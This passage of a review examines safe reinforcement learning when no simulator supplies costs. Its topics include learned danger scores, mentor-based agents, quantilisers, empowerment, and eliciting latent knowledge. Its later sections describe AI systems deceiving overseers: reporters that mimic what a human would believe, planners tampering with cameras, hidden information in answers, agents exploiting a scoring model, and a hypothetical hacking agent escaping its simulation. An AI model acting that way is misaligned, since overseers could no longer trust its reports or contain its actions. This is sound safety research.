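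A hazard detector would behave this way, but Tetteh and Fleming did not repeat the tests with distant hazards and rewritten sentences on the larger model, so it may be responding to a different feature of the scene. Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images, gave a weaker rise, which was clear in 72% of repetitions. The danger score also rose in the small CLIP model when the researchers replaced the eight sentences with two short labels, one for safe conditions and one for danger, so the wording can matter as much as the model.

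All three models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The audit can be used to test newer models, but its results don't predict how they would perform.

### SafeDojo and trained safety scores

The strongest results for a learned danger score come from models trained on examples of harm. *SafeDojo* (2026) improves a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The robot must complete household-style tasks without touching obstacles.

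The researchers fine-tuned a video model to predict what the camera would show after each action, and used it as a world model. They then trained a small network, the safety head, which takes the current latent state and the proposed actions and estimates the probability of contact at each of the next eight steps. CLIP's score, by contrast, depends only on an image of what has already happened.

All further learning takes place in the world model, where the policy generates 16 imagined attempts at each task. A separate network scores each attempt's progress, and the attempt's cost is the average risk of its 16 riskiest steps. A Lagrangian update then shifts the policy towards attempts with more progress and less risk.

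On recordings kept out of training, the safety head ranked a step with contact above one without it 91% to 97% of the time, depending on the group of tasks. The comparable figure for κ was 78% to 82% on two levels of the racing task, but Tetteh and Fleming note that it came from the frames they had used to fit κ and concerned contact already under way. In one task, removing the safety head lowered the share of attempts that succeeded without a collision from 48% to 38%.

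On the easier level of the benchmark, with obstacles near the target, SafeDojo succeeded without a collision in 53.25% of attempts. The policy it started from reached 39%, and SafeVLA, a constrained method that learns directly in the simulator, reached 45%. On a second level, with obstacles in new places, SafeDojo and SafeVLA were nearly equal, at 49.62% and 49.50%.

SafeDojo's advantage over SafeVLA comes from finishing more tasks. On the easier level, SafeDojo completed 64.5% of attempts, including those with a collision, and SafeVLA completed 54.25%. About 17% of each method's completed attempts included a collision, compared with 25% for the starting policy. By this measure, the learned score matched the simulator's cost at reducing collisions.

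On a real robot arm, SafeDojo succeeded without a collision in 70% of attempts across five tasks, the highest rate among the methods tested, though the number of trials was modest. Its adaptation used 50 collision-free demonstrations per task and no recordings of real accidents.

Much like the latent shields and filters, SafeDojo learns to predict the simulator's cost signal before policy training, so the policy can train without it. Every example of harm still came from simulation, with 750 attempts that had a collision and 750 that didn't for each group of tasks. The labels record only whether contact occurred, so SafeDojo's score can't distinguish a gentle touch from a damaging blow.

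### Verdicts on the substitutes

Constrained learning works less well when a person's verdicts replace the simulator's cost. The inferred cost is too high in some places, which makes the agent more cautious than necessary, and too low wherever the person regularly misses a harm. The scripted experiments measured the first error but not the second, because a script that reads the true cost misses no harms. It is still unknown how well RLSF or TraCeS would work with tired or inconsistent people.

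Constraints learned from demonstrations target the wrong things when the expert avoids something for reasons unrelated to harm. A human blocker remains almost as effective while the person is watching and can recognise the danger in time, but blocking becomes less effective once the classifier takes over. None of these methods needs a complete list of unsafe states in advance, but the person has to recognise harm when it appears.

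The frozen CLIP ViT-B/32 score is misdirected, at least on the racing task where the audit examined it. If it were the only cost signal, the agent could lower its measured danger by keeping the camera pointed along the track, whatever else it did. There is not enough evidence for a verdict on ViT-L/14 or Qwen2-VL-7B.

The predictions of a trained score such as SafeDojo's can be wrong, but the score does track the harm recorded in its labels. It could not be trained without labelled collisions. It also would not detect a spilled drink or a broken promise to stay out of a room, because its training examples contain only contacts.

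## Methods that need no list of unsafe states

Other methods try to avoid harms that nobody has described or labelled. Any such method has a limit that better encoders would not remove.

### Two mazes with the same history

Suppose the ball maze has a gap in one wall that the ball has never entered. The gap could be a shortcut to the goal, or it could lead to a drop from which nobody can retrieve the ball. Everything the agent has observed so far, including how the gap looks, would be the same in either case.

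Let p be the probability that the agent ever enters the gap. The agent's data are identical in both mazes until it enters, so p is the same in both. The agent loses the ball with probability p in the maze with the drop, and misses the shortcut with probability 1 − p in the maze with the shortcut. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is ½ or more. The agent can stay safe by never entering, but no rule for choosing makes it both safe in the first maze and successful in the second.

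Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. It depends on three premises: the agent cannot undo the harm, nobody resets it afterwards, and it has no information beyond its own data. Published guarantees drop at least one of these premises. Most assume that the agent can recover from any error, often because someone resets it at regular intervals, which is easy in a simulator. Some compare the agent only with the best policy from wherever it has ended up, so a ball that has already fallen does not count against it. Other guarantees give the agent prior knowledge, such as a policy known to be safe, and a few let it ask for help.

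Reading the true state would not help here, because the coordinates of the gap don't indicate what lies beyond it. A simulator avoids this problem by running the physics forward or by putting the ball back.

### Agents that never stop exploring

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that for any given event, a *strongly asymptotically optimal* agent will, with probability 1, either cause the event or lose the ability to cause it. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best available from its current position. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated. The theorem assumes that no course of action in the true environment earns near-maximal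 reward forever.

The proof uses a pair of environments much like the two mazes. Suppose the agent tries some course of action only nine times, although it has endless opportunities to try it again. Cohen and colleagues construct a second environment that is identical to the real one until the tenth try and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent never makes the tenth try, so its data never distinguish the two environments, and in the second it keeps missing the maximum reward. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore try everything again and again. If one course of action has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 500 tries is at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

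One could object that an agent doesn't need to be optimal in every computable environment. Cohen and colleagues similarly conclude that safe exploration needs a different goal. They give an example in which a Bayesian agent, one that weighs possible environments by their probability, sensibly stops exploring. One action always gives a reward of ½. Another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that it always gives 0. At the start, the second action is worth trying because doing so has an expected value of 0.5875, against 0.5. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will always give 0 is 102/103, and another try is no longer worth the lost reward. The agent then stops exploring, so it won't discover the change if the action starts giving 1 at step 101.

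### Letting a mentor explore

A mentor who knows about the drop can supply the missing information. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. Mentee is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from the mentor's next few actions. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so it eventually runs out of things to learn and the probability of a handover falls to zero. Its expected reward eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's.

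Mentee was tested on 10-by-10 grids with hidden traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The agents knew the layout of the grid and that each cell was empty or held a wall, a reward or a trap, so they still had a list of states.

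Mentee can still act dangerously when the mentor isn't in control. It then maximises expected reward under its current beliefs, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a bad generalisation could lead to its destruction.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, address this weakness with an agent that plans as follows:

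1. It ranks its possible models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until they cover more than a fraction β of its belief.
2. It finds the policy with the highest expected reward in the worst of these models.
3. It hands over to the mentor if every policy has a worst-case value of zero, or if a randomly sampled guess about the mentor and the world suggests that the mentor could do much better.

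Their main safety theorem concerns any event E that has not yet happened. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the initial probability of the true model. The constant c compares it with a twin model, which is identical until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Until E happens, both models fit the data equally well, so the agent can't rule out the twin. If β is high enough, the twin stays among the models the agent considers, and any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The indistinguishable environment that drives Cohen and colleagues' agents into danger therefore keeps this one out of it.

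Nobody has to describe E, but the agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. Suppose the true model starts with a probability of 0.001 and the twin is a hundredth as likely. To keep the risk of causing E below 5%, the agent has to consider models covering 99.99995% of its belief. Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor could act alone for a while first, which would make the true model more probable. If its probability rose to 0.9, the agent would only have to consider models covering about 99.96% of its belief.

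The theorem also requires the agent's set of models to contain the true one. A program must be able to detect E from the record of actions, observations and rewards within set limits on time and memory. The guarantee covers only unprecedented events, so if the mentor has already broken a vase, it no longer covers the agent breaking vases. If the agent observes a latent state, the record contains only what the encoder keeps, and the guarantee does not cover events that cannot be detected from that record.

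The agent avoids harmless novelty for the same reason it avoids catastrophe. Cohen and Hutter mention earlier experiments by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. They respond with their proof that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor. It can also do better. For example, if heads earns 1, tails earns ½ and the mentor flips a fair coin, the agent learns to favour heads. The larger problem is that the method can be computed only for very simple sets of models. For a realistic agent, it is undefined even with a simulator.

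### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, measure how similar situations are instead of using Bayesian calculations. In each round, the agent receives an input and either acts or asks a mentor. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's chance of survival is the product of these probabilities over all rounds. The agent never observes the probabilities, so the mentor's answers are its only feedback. The goal is for the agent to become almost as safe as the mentor while asking in a shrinking share of rounds.

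The key assumption is *local generalisation*. If the agent in situation x copies the mentor's answer from situation x′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe that round differs from the mentor's chance in x by at most L times the distance between x and x′. With L = 0.1 and a distance of 0.2, copying adds at most 0.02 to the risk.

That alone isn't enough. Suppose there are a million rounds, and the inputs fall into 10,000 sections, each with its own correct action. An agent that asks only 1,000 questions has no information about at least 9,000 sections and guesses wrong about half the time there. With L = 1 and all inputs between 0 and 1, a wrong guess can carry an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000. About 450,000 such guesses reduce the chance of survival to around 1 in 77,000. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any agent that asks in a vanishing share of rounds is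 almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

The positive result also assumes that the mentor's policy comes from a known set of policies that is simple enough to learn. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action, and the agent looks for the most similar past situation in which the mentor chose that action. If that situation is too far from the current one, the agent asks the mentor for help. The learning algorithm limits the number of mistakes and the distance check limits the harm from each, so the total extra risk goes to zero. A 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this to agents that must also earn reward in an environment with irreversible actions and no resets. Earlier guarantees of this kind, by Kosoy and by Maillard and colleagues, assumed a finite list of states, so the agent could eventually ask about each one.

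The first of two problems with latent states is their size. In the 2025 safety result, the limit on questions over T steps grows in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions. Ignoring constants, the limit for a million steps is 100,000 questions in two dimensions but about 965,000 in the 192 dimensions of the maze's latent state. These are worst-case limits, and a real agent might ask far fewer questions, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

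The second problem is that an encoder can give dangerous and safe situations almost the same latent state, as the maze planner's did. If the typical distance between scenes is 1, moving the block shifted the latent state by about 0.00001. L would have to be at least 100,000 for that shift to turn a safe push into a certain collision, and local generalisation would then work only between nearly identical latent states.

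Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which cancer risk jumps when a spot on an X-ray grows from 3 to 3.1 mm. They argue that a better encoding would place the two spots far apart, and that the agent doesn't need this encoding, only a way to measure how far it is from the nearest relevant question. But a detector that reads the planner's latent state would rate the moved block as familiar, so the agent would not ask the mentor. Mentor-based learning therefore works less well on a latent state, especially where the encoder has dropped a hazard.

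A mentor also has to be safe and available. The mentor does not have to define danger or recognise it in advance, which is an advantage over the human blocker. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person may never end up in a complicated failure themselves but still not notice when an agent is heading for one.

Practical systems sometimes rely on a weaker kind of help. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained agents on continuous control tasks to detect and avoid irreversible states, and to ask for help if they entered one. Their method needed less experience and fewer interventions than existing ones. In their example of an irreversible state, a robot arm has pushed an object off a table and can't retrieve it, but a person can. This kind of help works as a reset, so it can't prevent harm that people can't undo.

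### Staying close to a trusted policy

An agent can also use a trusted policy without asking its owner questions. Jessica Taylor's *quantiliser* does this by limiting how strongly the agent optimises. It takes the plans the trusted policy might choose and ranks them by estimated reward. It then keeps the top-ranked plans that together make up a fraction q of the policy's probability, and picks one of them at random, in proportion to how likely the policy is to choose it.

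No plan can then become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted policy. For any cost that is never negative, it follows that

expected cost of the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the trusted policy.

Suppose the trusted policy picks uniformly at random from 1,000 plans, and one of them does 1,000 units of damage while the rest do none. The policy's expected damage is 1 unit. With q = 0.1, the quantiliser picks uniformly at random from the best 100 plans. If the damaging plan is among them, the quantiliser has a 1 in 100 chance of picking it, so the expected damage is 10 units, exactly the limit. An agent that always takes the top-ranked plan would do 1,000 units of damage if the estimate ranked that plan first.

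The designer doesn't need to know which plans are harmful, but the trusted policy must already be very safe. If the trusted policy often does a little harm, the quantiliser may do more harm. The quantiliser also can't pick a plan that the trusted policy would never pick, which limits its performance. The bound on harm weakens quickly if the agent chooses step by step. With q = 0.1 at each of 10 steps, a sequence of actions can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the trusted policy, so the method works best when the agent chooses whole plans.

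The bound holds even for harms that the agent can't see, if the trusted policy works from the same information as the agent. In practice, the trusted policy may be a person, and the agent may have only a learned imitation that reads the agent's latent state. If the person steers around the block but the encoder drops it, the imitation lacks the information to do the same. Imitations also give some probability to actions the person would never take. If the imitation gives a disastrous plan a probability of 1 in 10,000 and q is 0.001, the quantiliser might pick that plan 10% of the time. Losing the simulator therefore doesn't affect a quantiliser that can sample from the trusted policy itself, but it weakens one that relies on an imitation.

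Another approach subtracts a penalty from the reward when the agent's behaviour diverges from the trusted policy's. Comparing only actions can miss a lot, since one different turn early in an episode can put the agent in a different corridor for the rest of it. Comparing the states visited catches this. One such measure is the chi-squared divergence,

χ² = Σ (share of time the agent spends in s − share the trusted policy spends)² / (share the trusted policy spends),

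summed over all states s. If the cost depends only on the state, the agent's average cost exceeds the trusted policy's by at most √χ² × σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the trusted policy's cost. If that policy is in a harmful state 1% of the time, at a cost of 1, then σ is about 0.1. A divergence of 0.25 then limits the agent's average cost to about 0.06.

The penalty needs no labels, but it applies to harmless new routes as well as dangerous ones, which makes it harder for the agent to improve. When computed on latent states, it can also miss harm. Merging states can only reduce the measured divergence, so if the encoder leaves out the vase, the penalty is the same whether or not the agent breaks it. The penalty then does not discourage breaking the vase, though it may still discourage other harms.

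### Keeping options open

*Empowerment* measures how much control an agent has over its future. The usual definition is the amount of information the agent's actions can carry into its later sensor readings. For a deterministic robot in continuous space, that amount is infinite everywhere, so *C-STEP* (Daubt and Redder, 2026) instead uses the logarithm of the volume of space the robot can reach within a set time without colliding. A drone flying fast towards a wall has little empowerment because most of its possible paths end in a crash.

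To estimate the volume, C-STEP samples 150 sequences of controls, simulates each for one second and records where the drone ends up. It estimates the total region covered by the end points and subtracts the part associated with collisions. The agent's reward is

task reward × log(c × reachable volume),

where a smaller c makes the agent more cautious. The formula has an awkward side effect. When c times the volume is below 1, the logarithm is negative, so a higher task reward makes the total worse. In a tight space, the agent then has a reason to stay away from its goal.

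Daubt and Redder tested it in simulation on 100 layouts of a drone course:

| Agent | Success rate | Time to clear the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 82% | 6.56 s |
| C-STEP, c = 10 | 89% | 6.91 s |
| C-STEP, c = 1 | 92% | 7.77 s |
| C-STEP, c = 0.5 | 99% | 7.63 s |

The most cautious agent also spent 86% less time within 10 cm of an obstacle. But the ordinary agent's only penalty for a crash was that the episode ended, so a simple collision penalty might have produced some of the same improvement. Daubt and Redder did not compare C-STEP with other safety methods, run significance tests or try it on a physical drone, and they offer no formal guarantee.

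C-STEP doesn't need a description of the safe states, but its simulator has to mark which trajectories end in a collision, and those marks are also safety labels. Daubt and Redder reply that the agent needs only known dynamics and a sensor or estimate that predicts whether a path will end unsafely, not a map. A drone with lidar might be able to predict whether a path will hit a wall.

Estimating empowerment would be harder with a learned latent state. C-STEP measures the volume spanned by final positions, which have two or three coordinates. In a 192-dimensional latent space, 150 points span zero volume, so the logarithm of the volume is undefined. Earlier work by Mohamed and Rezende estimates empowerment with a learned bound, which would avoid this problem. But the agent could then raise its score by reaching situations that the encoder represents in great detail, whether or not they were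 safe. Empowerment is also undefined without a way to predict the results of actions.

Even a perfect measure of an agent's options would miss harm that leaves those options intact. A drone that knocks a vase off a shelf is no more restricted than before, and may have more room to fly. Attainable utility preservation penalises gains in ability as well as losses, but an agent that maximises empowerment has a reason to gain as much control as it can.

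### Starting from a cautious policy

SOOPER hands over to a cautious policy, which it uses as prior knowledge, when its budget is at risk. Wendl and colleagues require this policy to stay within budget under every version of the dynamics that the designer considers possible. One way to get such a policy is to set a limit on how far reality may differ from a simulator and train for the worst case within that limit. Another is to train on recordings and penalise the policy for leaving familiar situations.

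SOOPER then uses its learned world model to look for a better policy. An imagined episode ends when the real agent would have handed control to the cautious policy, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would have earned from there. The agent therefore learns to avoid a handover only if it can find a better alternative. It also gets a bonus for visiting uncertain situations, because the pessimistic estimate of risk may at first rule out the best safe policy.

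In five tasks where the starting policy had trained under the wrong dynamics, SOOPER stayed within budget throughout and performed at least as well as every other method that did. The theory avoids the problem of the two mazes by assuming that dynamics and costs change gradually, so nearby experience gives the agent some warning. It also assumes that someone resets the agent between episodes. Wendl and colleagues describe learning from a single run without resets as an open problem.

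This approach replaces the list of unsafe states with a cautious policy and a cost at every step, so it misses any harm the cost leaves out. The test on image embeddings suggests that using a latent state need not make the method much worse, although the encoder had already been trained on the same task under altered dynamics. Like other constrained methods, SOOPER is undefined without a cost signal. A designer could still run the cautious policy alone, which would be as safe as before but would never improve.

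## Would these techniques carry over to a general agent trained in simulation?

Somebody who understands the agent's world has to supply the cautious policy, mentor or cost signal. That was easy in most of the experiments so far, because the agent had one task in one small world. Some developers now train a single agent across many simulated worlds so that it can cope with new ones. One example is SIMA 2, a Google DeepMind agent that plays 3D video games by reading the screen and operating a keyboard and mouse. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes this kind of training as a possible path towards robots that act in the physical world.

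The case against carrying the safety techniques over to such an agent has four premises:

1. Most of the techniques need a description of harm that comes from outside the agent.
2. A general agent will meet situations that nobody listed in advance.
3. A description in the designer's terms works only if someone can locate the same things in the agent's own representation.
4. Learned substitutes for the description become unreliable away from the data they learned from.

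If all four hold, a technique that works in a simulator may lose its guarantee, or stop measuring harm, once the agent leaves the simulator. An incomplete list of harms would be enough to cause this, and so would a complete list that nobody can connect to the agent's representation. A defender of the techniques has to address both problems or show that a learned substitute avoids them.

### A description of harm from outside

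Attainable utility preservation, quantilisers and agents that consult a mentor all work without a list of unsafe states, but they still depend on human judgement. Someone has to choose goals that involve things people care about, or supply a policy or a mentor that is already safe.

A more serious objection is that a general agent might already have learned what harm is. SIMA Team built SIMA 2 by further training Gemini, Google's language and vision model, on recorded gameplay. When a user asked it to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it inferred that the user meant the red one. A model that has learned the colour of tomatoes has presumably also learned that burning down people's houses harms them.

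But Gemini learned this from material that people produced, so the description of harm still came from outside, only earlier and in a vaguer form. A Lagrangian method or a shield also can't use this knowledge until some component turns it into a cost or a label. The premise therefore holds, although the outside description doesn't have to be a handwritten rule.

### Worlds with a table of objects

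A designer doesn't have to list every situation if a rule can cover them all. "Don't touch the hazards" applies to any arrangement of hazards, including ones the designer never imagined. But a rule is only useful for training if something can check it in each new situation, and simulators differ greatly in whether they allow that.

XLand is close to the ideal case. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) built it to generate 3D worlds and games automatically, and trained one agent on 700,000 games (*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*). The simulator stores the position, orientation and velocity of every object and player. A small set of relations (near, on, seeing, holding and their opposites) turns this state into facts with a value of 1 if true and 0 if false.

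A goal in XLand is a list of options, each made up of one or more of these facts. For example, a player's goal could be to hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or else to stand on the orange floor. The reward at each step is

r(s) = max over options of (min over the facts in that option).

If the player holds the purple sphere but isn't near the yellow one, the facts in the first option are 1 and 0, so that option's minimum is 0. If the player is also standing on the orange floor, the second option is 1, and so is the reward. The agent receives camera images, a few readings such as whether it is holding something, and its goal, but never the coordinates.

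A designer could write a cost in the same way, such as 1 whenever a yellow pyramid is near a black cube. The simulator could then compute that cost in every world, including worlds it generates later. XLand's movable objects come in three colours and four shapes, which makes 12 kinds and 66 pairs of different kinds. A designer could decide in an afternoon which of the 66 pairs are dangerous.

This works because the same people built the world and the set of relations used to describe it. Those relations cover everything that matters in XLand because very little can go wrong there. Objects there are rigid, so they can't break. A general agent would soon encounter events that these relations can't express.

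### Worlds without one

Commercial video games are richer, but they don't generally give outside programs access to their state. SIMA Team trained an agent on seven of them, including No Man's Sky and Valheim. To test whether the agent had succeeded at a task, the team wrote programs that read on-screen text or checked pixel colours and the agent's key presses. Where no such program was practical, five people judged each video.

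A designer could detect some harms in the same way, but only those that the game displays. Even when the designer detects an event correctly, they may not be able to tell whether it was harmful. For instance, hunting a deer is one of the tasks in Valheim, so a rule against killing animals would penalise the agent for doing what the user asked. The designer would need a different rule for each game, and perhaps for each instruction.

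Generative simulators don't store objects at all. Genie 3, another Google DeepMind system, is a neural network that creates a world from a text description or an image and generates new frames as the agent moves. The network may represent a vase somewhere in its activations, but it has no table listing the vase's position. To write a cost function based on that position, someone would first have to find the vase in the network, which is the same problem as finding the block in the ball maze's latent state.

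SIMA Team worked around the missing state by using Gemini in three roles. One model sets tasks, SIMA 2 attempts them, and another model scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The team adjusted the scoring instructions until the scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of recordings. SIMA 2 then trained in ASKA, a Viking survival game that was new to it. At first it succeeded at fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, but after several rounds of training it passed the threshold on all of them. The same method raised its scores in Genie 3 worlds.

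In principle, the scoring model could score harm as well. SIMA Team name two criteria: task completion and directedness, which means not performing unnecessary actions. Directedness might prevent some damage by accident, but an agent that tramples crops on the shortest route to some berries still meets this criterion. The safety measures they describe concern who gets early access to the agent and don't include a penalty for harm during training.

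Dreamer 4, a successor to the DreamerV3 agent behind several of the earlier methods, gets its rewards from recordings. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, used 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing Minecraft, annotated with events in the game. They turned those events into rewards for 20 tasks and trained a network to predict the rewards from the latent state. The policy then practised entirely inside the learned world model. Dreamer 4 became the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft without practising in the game itself, but it did so in only 0.7% of test episodes.

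Hafner and colleagues point out that a partly trained robot can be unsafe, which is one reason to train in imagination. Doing so prevents damage during training but doesn't teach the agent to avoid damage afterwards, because the training objective has no separate penalty for it. Apart from the reward, the only part of the objective that encourages caution is a term that keeps the policy close to an imitation of the human players.

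*SafeDojo*'s robot policy had a safety signal inside its learned world model, but that signal was based on collisions in a conventional simulator that stored object positions. The method still needed the table of objects at an earlier stage.

So a rule can handle unlisted situations if its author considered the kind of harm involved and the simulator stores the relevant state. In generative worlds, a learned detector must replace the stored state.

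Designers can also leave a whole category of harm off a list because they believe it can't happen. Suppose a laboratory trains an agent to break into simulated computer networks and believes the simulation is sealed off from the internet. It would then have little reason to penalize breaking into a real company's computers. If the agent could reach the internet after all, it could attack a real company, and the agent's training would record no harm.

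### When the agent replaces its model

Even if a designer writes a complete rule in terms of the simulator's coordinates, the agent's latent state has different variables, which may change as it learns. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes what can happen to a goal when an agent changes its model of the environment, or ontology. In one example, an agent has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmer defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model with no atoms in it, the goal no longer refers to anything the agent can calculate.

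The programmer could define the goal using sensor readings instead, since those stay the same whichever model the agent uses. De Blanc rejects this because people care about changes in the world, and a sensor reading is only a proxy that the agent might manipulate.

De Blanc proposes translating the goal into the new model. If U gives the value of each state in the old model, the agent needs a map φ from each new state to a set of probabilities over old states. The value of a new state is then the average of U under those probabilities. To find φ, de Blanc adds a second map in the other direction and adjusts both until the two models make similar predictions. For instance, if the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the answer back, the result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also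 predict similar sensor readings.

He tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four positions, then discovers it has five. It can sense only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. The best translation his program found matched the new right end with the old one, so the agent still knew where to go.

The same translation would work less well for a hazard in the middle. It matches the fourth of the five positions with the old third position and splits the new middle position almost equally between the old second and third. If the designer had marked the old third position as unsafe, the agent would treat the new middle position as about 50% unsafe. A real hole in the floor is either at that position or not, and the agent's sensors can't tell the middle positions apart.

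De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method also needs both models written out as finite lists of states, which an agent with a learned latent state doesn't have.

Researchers now call the general problem *ontology identification*, which means finding the parts of an AI system's model that correspond to things in a person's model. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) argues that this problem affects human values as well as engineering rules. People care about things they have to infer, such as whether a stranger is happy, which a photograph of the stranger smiling doesn't prove. An AI system that adopts a person's model of the world also adopts that person's mistakes. But a better model may contain nothing that corresponds to what the person cares about, as in Wentworth's extreme example of someone who cares about the happiness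 of ghosts.

He also gives the best reason for optimism. Trees form a real pattern because examining one helps predict what others are like. Even an alien with a very different model of the world would therefore probably have a concept of trees. Collisions and spills are also patterns of this kind, so a general agent that predicts the physical world well might represent them even if nobody trained it to do so specifically.

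This makes it more likely that the agent's model contains the concept, but someone still has to find it there. The concept may also be missing, as the block was missing from the maze planner's latent state.

### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, examines how hard the search could be. It starts with a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. A planner uses the model to find actions that lead to futures that look good, and some of those actions might tamper with the cameras. The model may have the information that tampering would occur, even though the predicted images don't show it.

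In the standard example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. People train a second network, the *reporter*, to read the latent state of the system's predictor and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They can check its answers only in situations they understand. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes two reporters that would do equally well on those checks. A *direct translator* answers according to what the latent state contains about the diamond, and a *human simulator* gives the answer a person watching the camera would believe. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is still there.

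The classifier in a latent safety filter is a reporter that outputs only whether a state is safe or failed. If a person labels each frame by eye, the classifier can match those labels by detecting spills or by detecting scenes that would look like spills to a person. The two methods give different results when the sweets land behind the bag. A filter that relies on the second method might let the robot spill sweets out of view.

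In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ways to train a direct translator, and received 197 proposals. It found a possible counterexample to each of the main types, including these:

| Proposal | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Reward the reporter if its answers vary with the latent state | It uses the latent state as a random seed to choose among answers that a person would find plausible |
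| Penalise it if its answers jump when the latent state barely changes | The latent state may work like a list of sentences, where adding "not" is a small change with a large effect |
| Reward it if its answers help another AI system | It hides extra information in the wording, or in answers that people can't check |
| Let it read only a small, fixed part of the latent state | The relevant fact may be stored in a different place each time |

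The proposal about jumps relies on an attractive idea, that a small change in the world should change a direct translator's answer only slightly. For example, a thief might raise a screen in front of the camera in one second, then try again in half a second, then a quarter. By the tenth attempt, the screen takes about two thousandths of a second and goes up entirely between two frames. Very little about the robbery has changed since the ninth attempt, but a human simulator would suddenly switch from "stolen" to "safe". The counterexample shows only that a small change in the world may not be a small change in the latent state.

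These are worst cases, and Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* says they may or may not come up in practice. It also expresses doubt that better training data alone could solve the problem, and suggests that training would probably have to take the model's internal structure into account.

A simulator with stored state seems to answer that doubt well, because it records the diamond's position however well the thief fools the camera. A designer could stage thousands of thefts with screens, fake diamonds and looped video, and label every one correctly. A human simulator would give wrong answers throughout this training, so the training would favour a reporter that tracks the diamond.

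The difficulty returns when the agent leaves the simulation. The training would cover only the tricks that are possible in the simulator, and a reporter could pass training by recognising those tricks. The Alignment Research Center assumes that some undetectable tampering has nothing in common, as far as people can tell, with the kinds they can detect. A comment in *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* points out that the useful evidence might exist before the tampering, and that people haven't learned which early signs matter, though the predictor has.

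This answer isn't available with a generative simulator, even during training. Dreamer 4's world model generates each frame from the previous 9.6 seconds. If a screen hides the diamond for longer than that, the model is no longer using any frame that showed it. There may then be no fact for a label to record about whether the diamond is still behind the screen.

Locating harm in the agent's representation is therefore a serious obstacle when the sensors can miss the harm, but a much smaller one when the harm is clearly visible. In the simulated car task, where the harm was visible, a latent safety filter did almost as well as one given the true state. But a guarantee for a general agent would also have to cover harms that the sensors can miss.

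### How far learned models reach

Learned substitutes now look less likely to fail away from their data than they did a few years ago. Hafner and colleagues trained a world model on video from all three of Minecraft's regions, but supplied the players' key presses and mouse movements for only one, the Overworld. The model still learned much of what actions do in the other two, the Nether and the End, which have different blocks, colours and landscapes. On two measures of image accuracy, it closed 76% and 80% of the gap between a model with no action data and one with all of it.

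Harm labels might generalize in the same way. A designer could label accidents in one region, and the model could apply what it learned to places it knew only from unlabelled video. SIMA 2 gives similar grounds for hope, because it completed tasks in 26 of the 50 Minecraft categories SIMA Team tried, although it had never trained on the game.

However, the world model needed video of the new places. In an earlier experiment, Hafner and colleagues trained one on the Overworld alone, and it predicted the Nether poorly. Ordinary video is plentiful, so this requirement is fairly easy to meet for familiar surroundings, but much harder for accidents that have never happened.

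The recordings can also give a misleading picture of how often things go wrong. When Hafner and colleagues trained their world model to predict what happens in Minecraft, they left out clips chosen for their successes, because the model would otherwise have generated overly optimistic futures. Safety data could have a similar bias. If skilled people made most of the recordings, few would show accidents, and a world model might learn that risky actions usually turn out well.

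A success rate that is good enough for skill may also be too low for safety. Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of episodes, which is impressive for a task that a player can usually retry after failing. A safety filter that caught 90% of irreversible accidents would still let through 10 in every 100.

After SIMA Team trained SIMA 2 on city scenes in Genie 3, its scores also rose on most tasks in natural landscapes. Those scores appear to come from the same Gemini-based model that supplied the rewards, so if that model consistently misjudged something, the agent could learn to exploit the mistake and score higher without getting better at the tasks. The ASKA results have better support, because the trained agent also got further through the game when people gave it instructions, and built a shelter within an hour.

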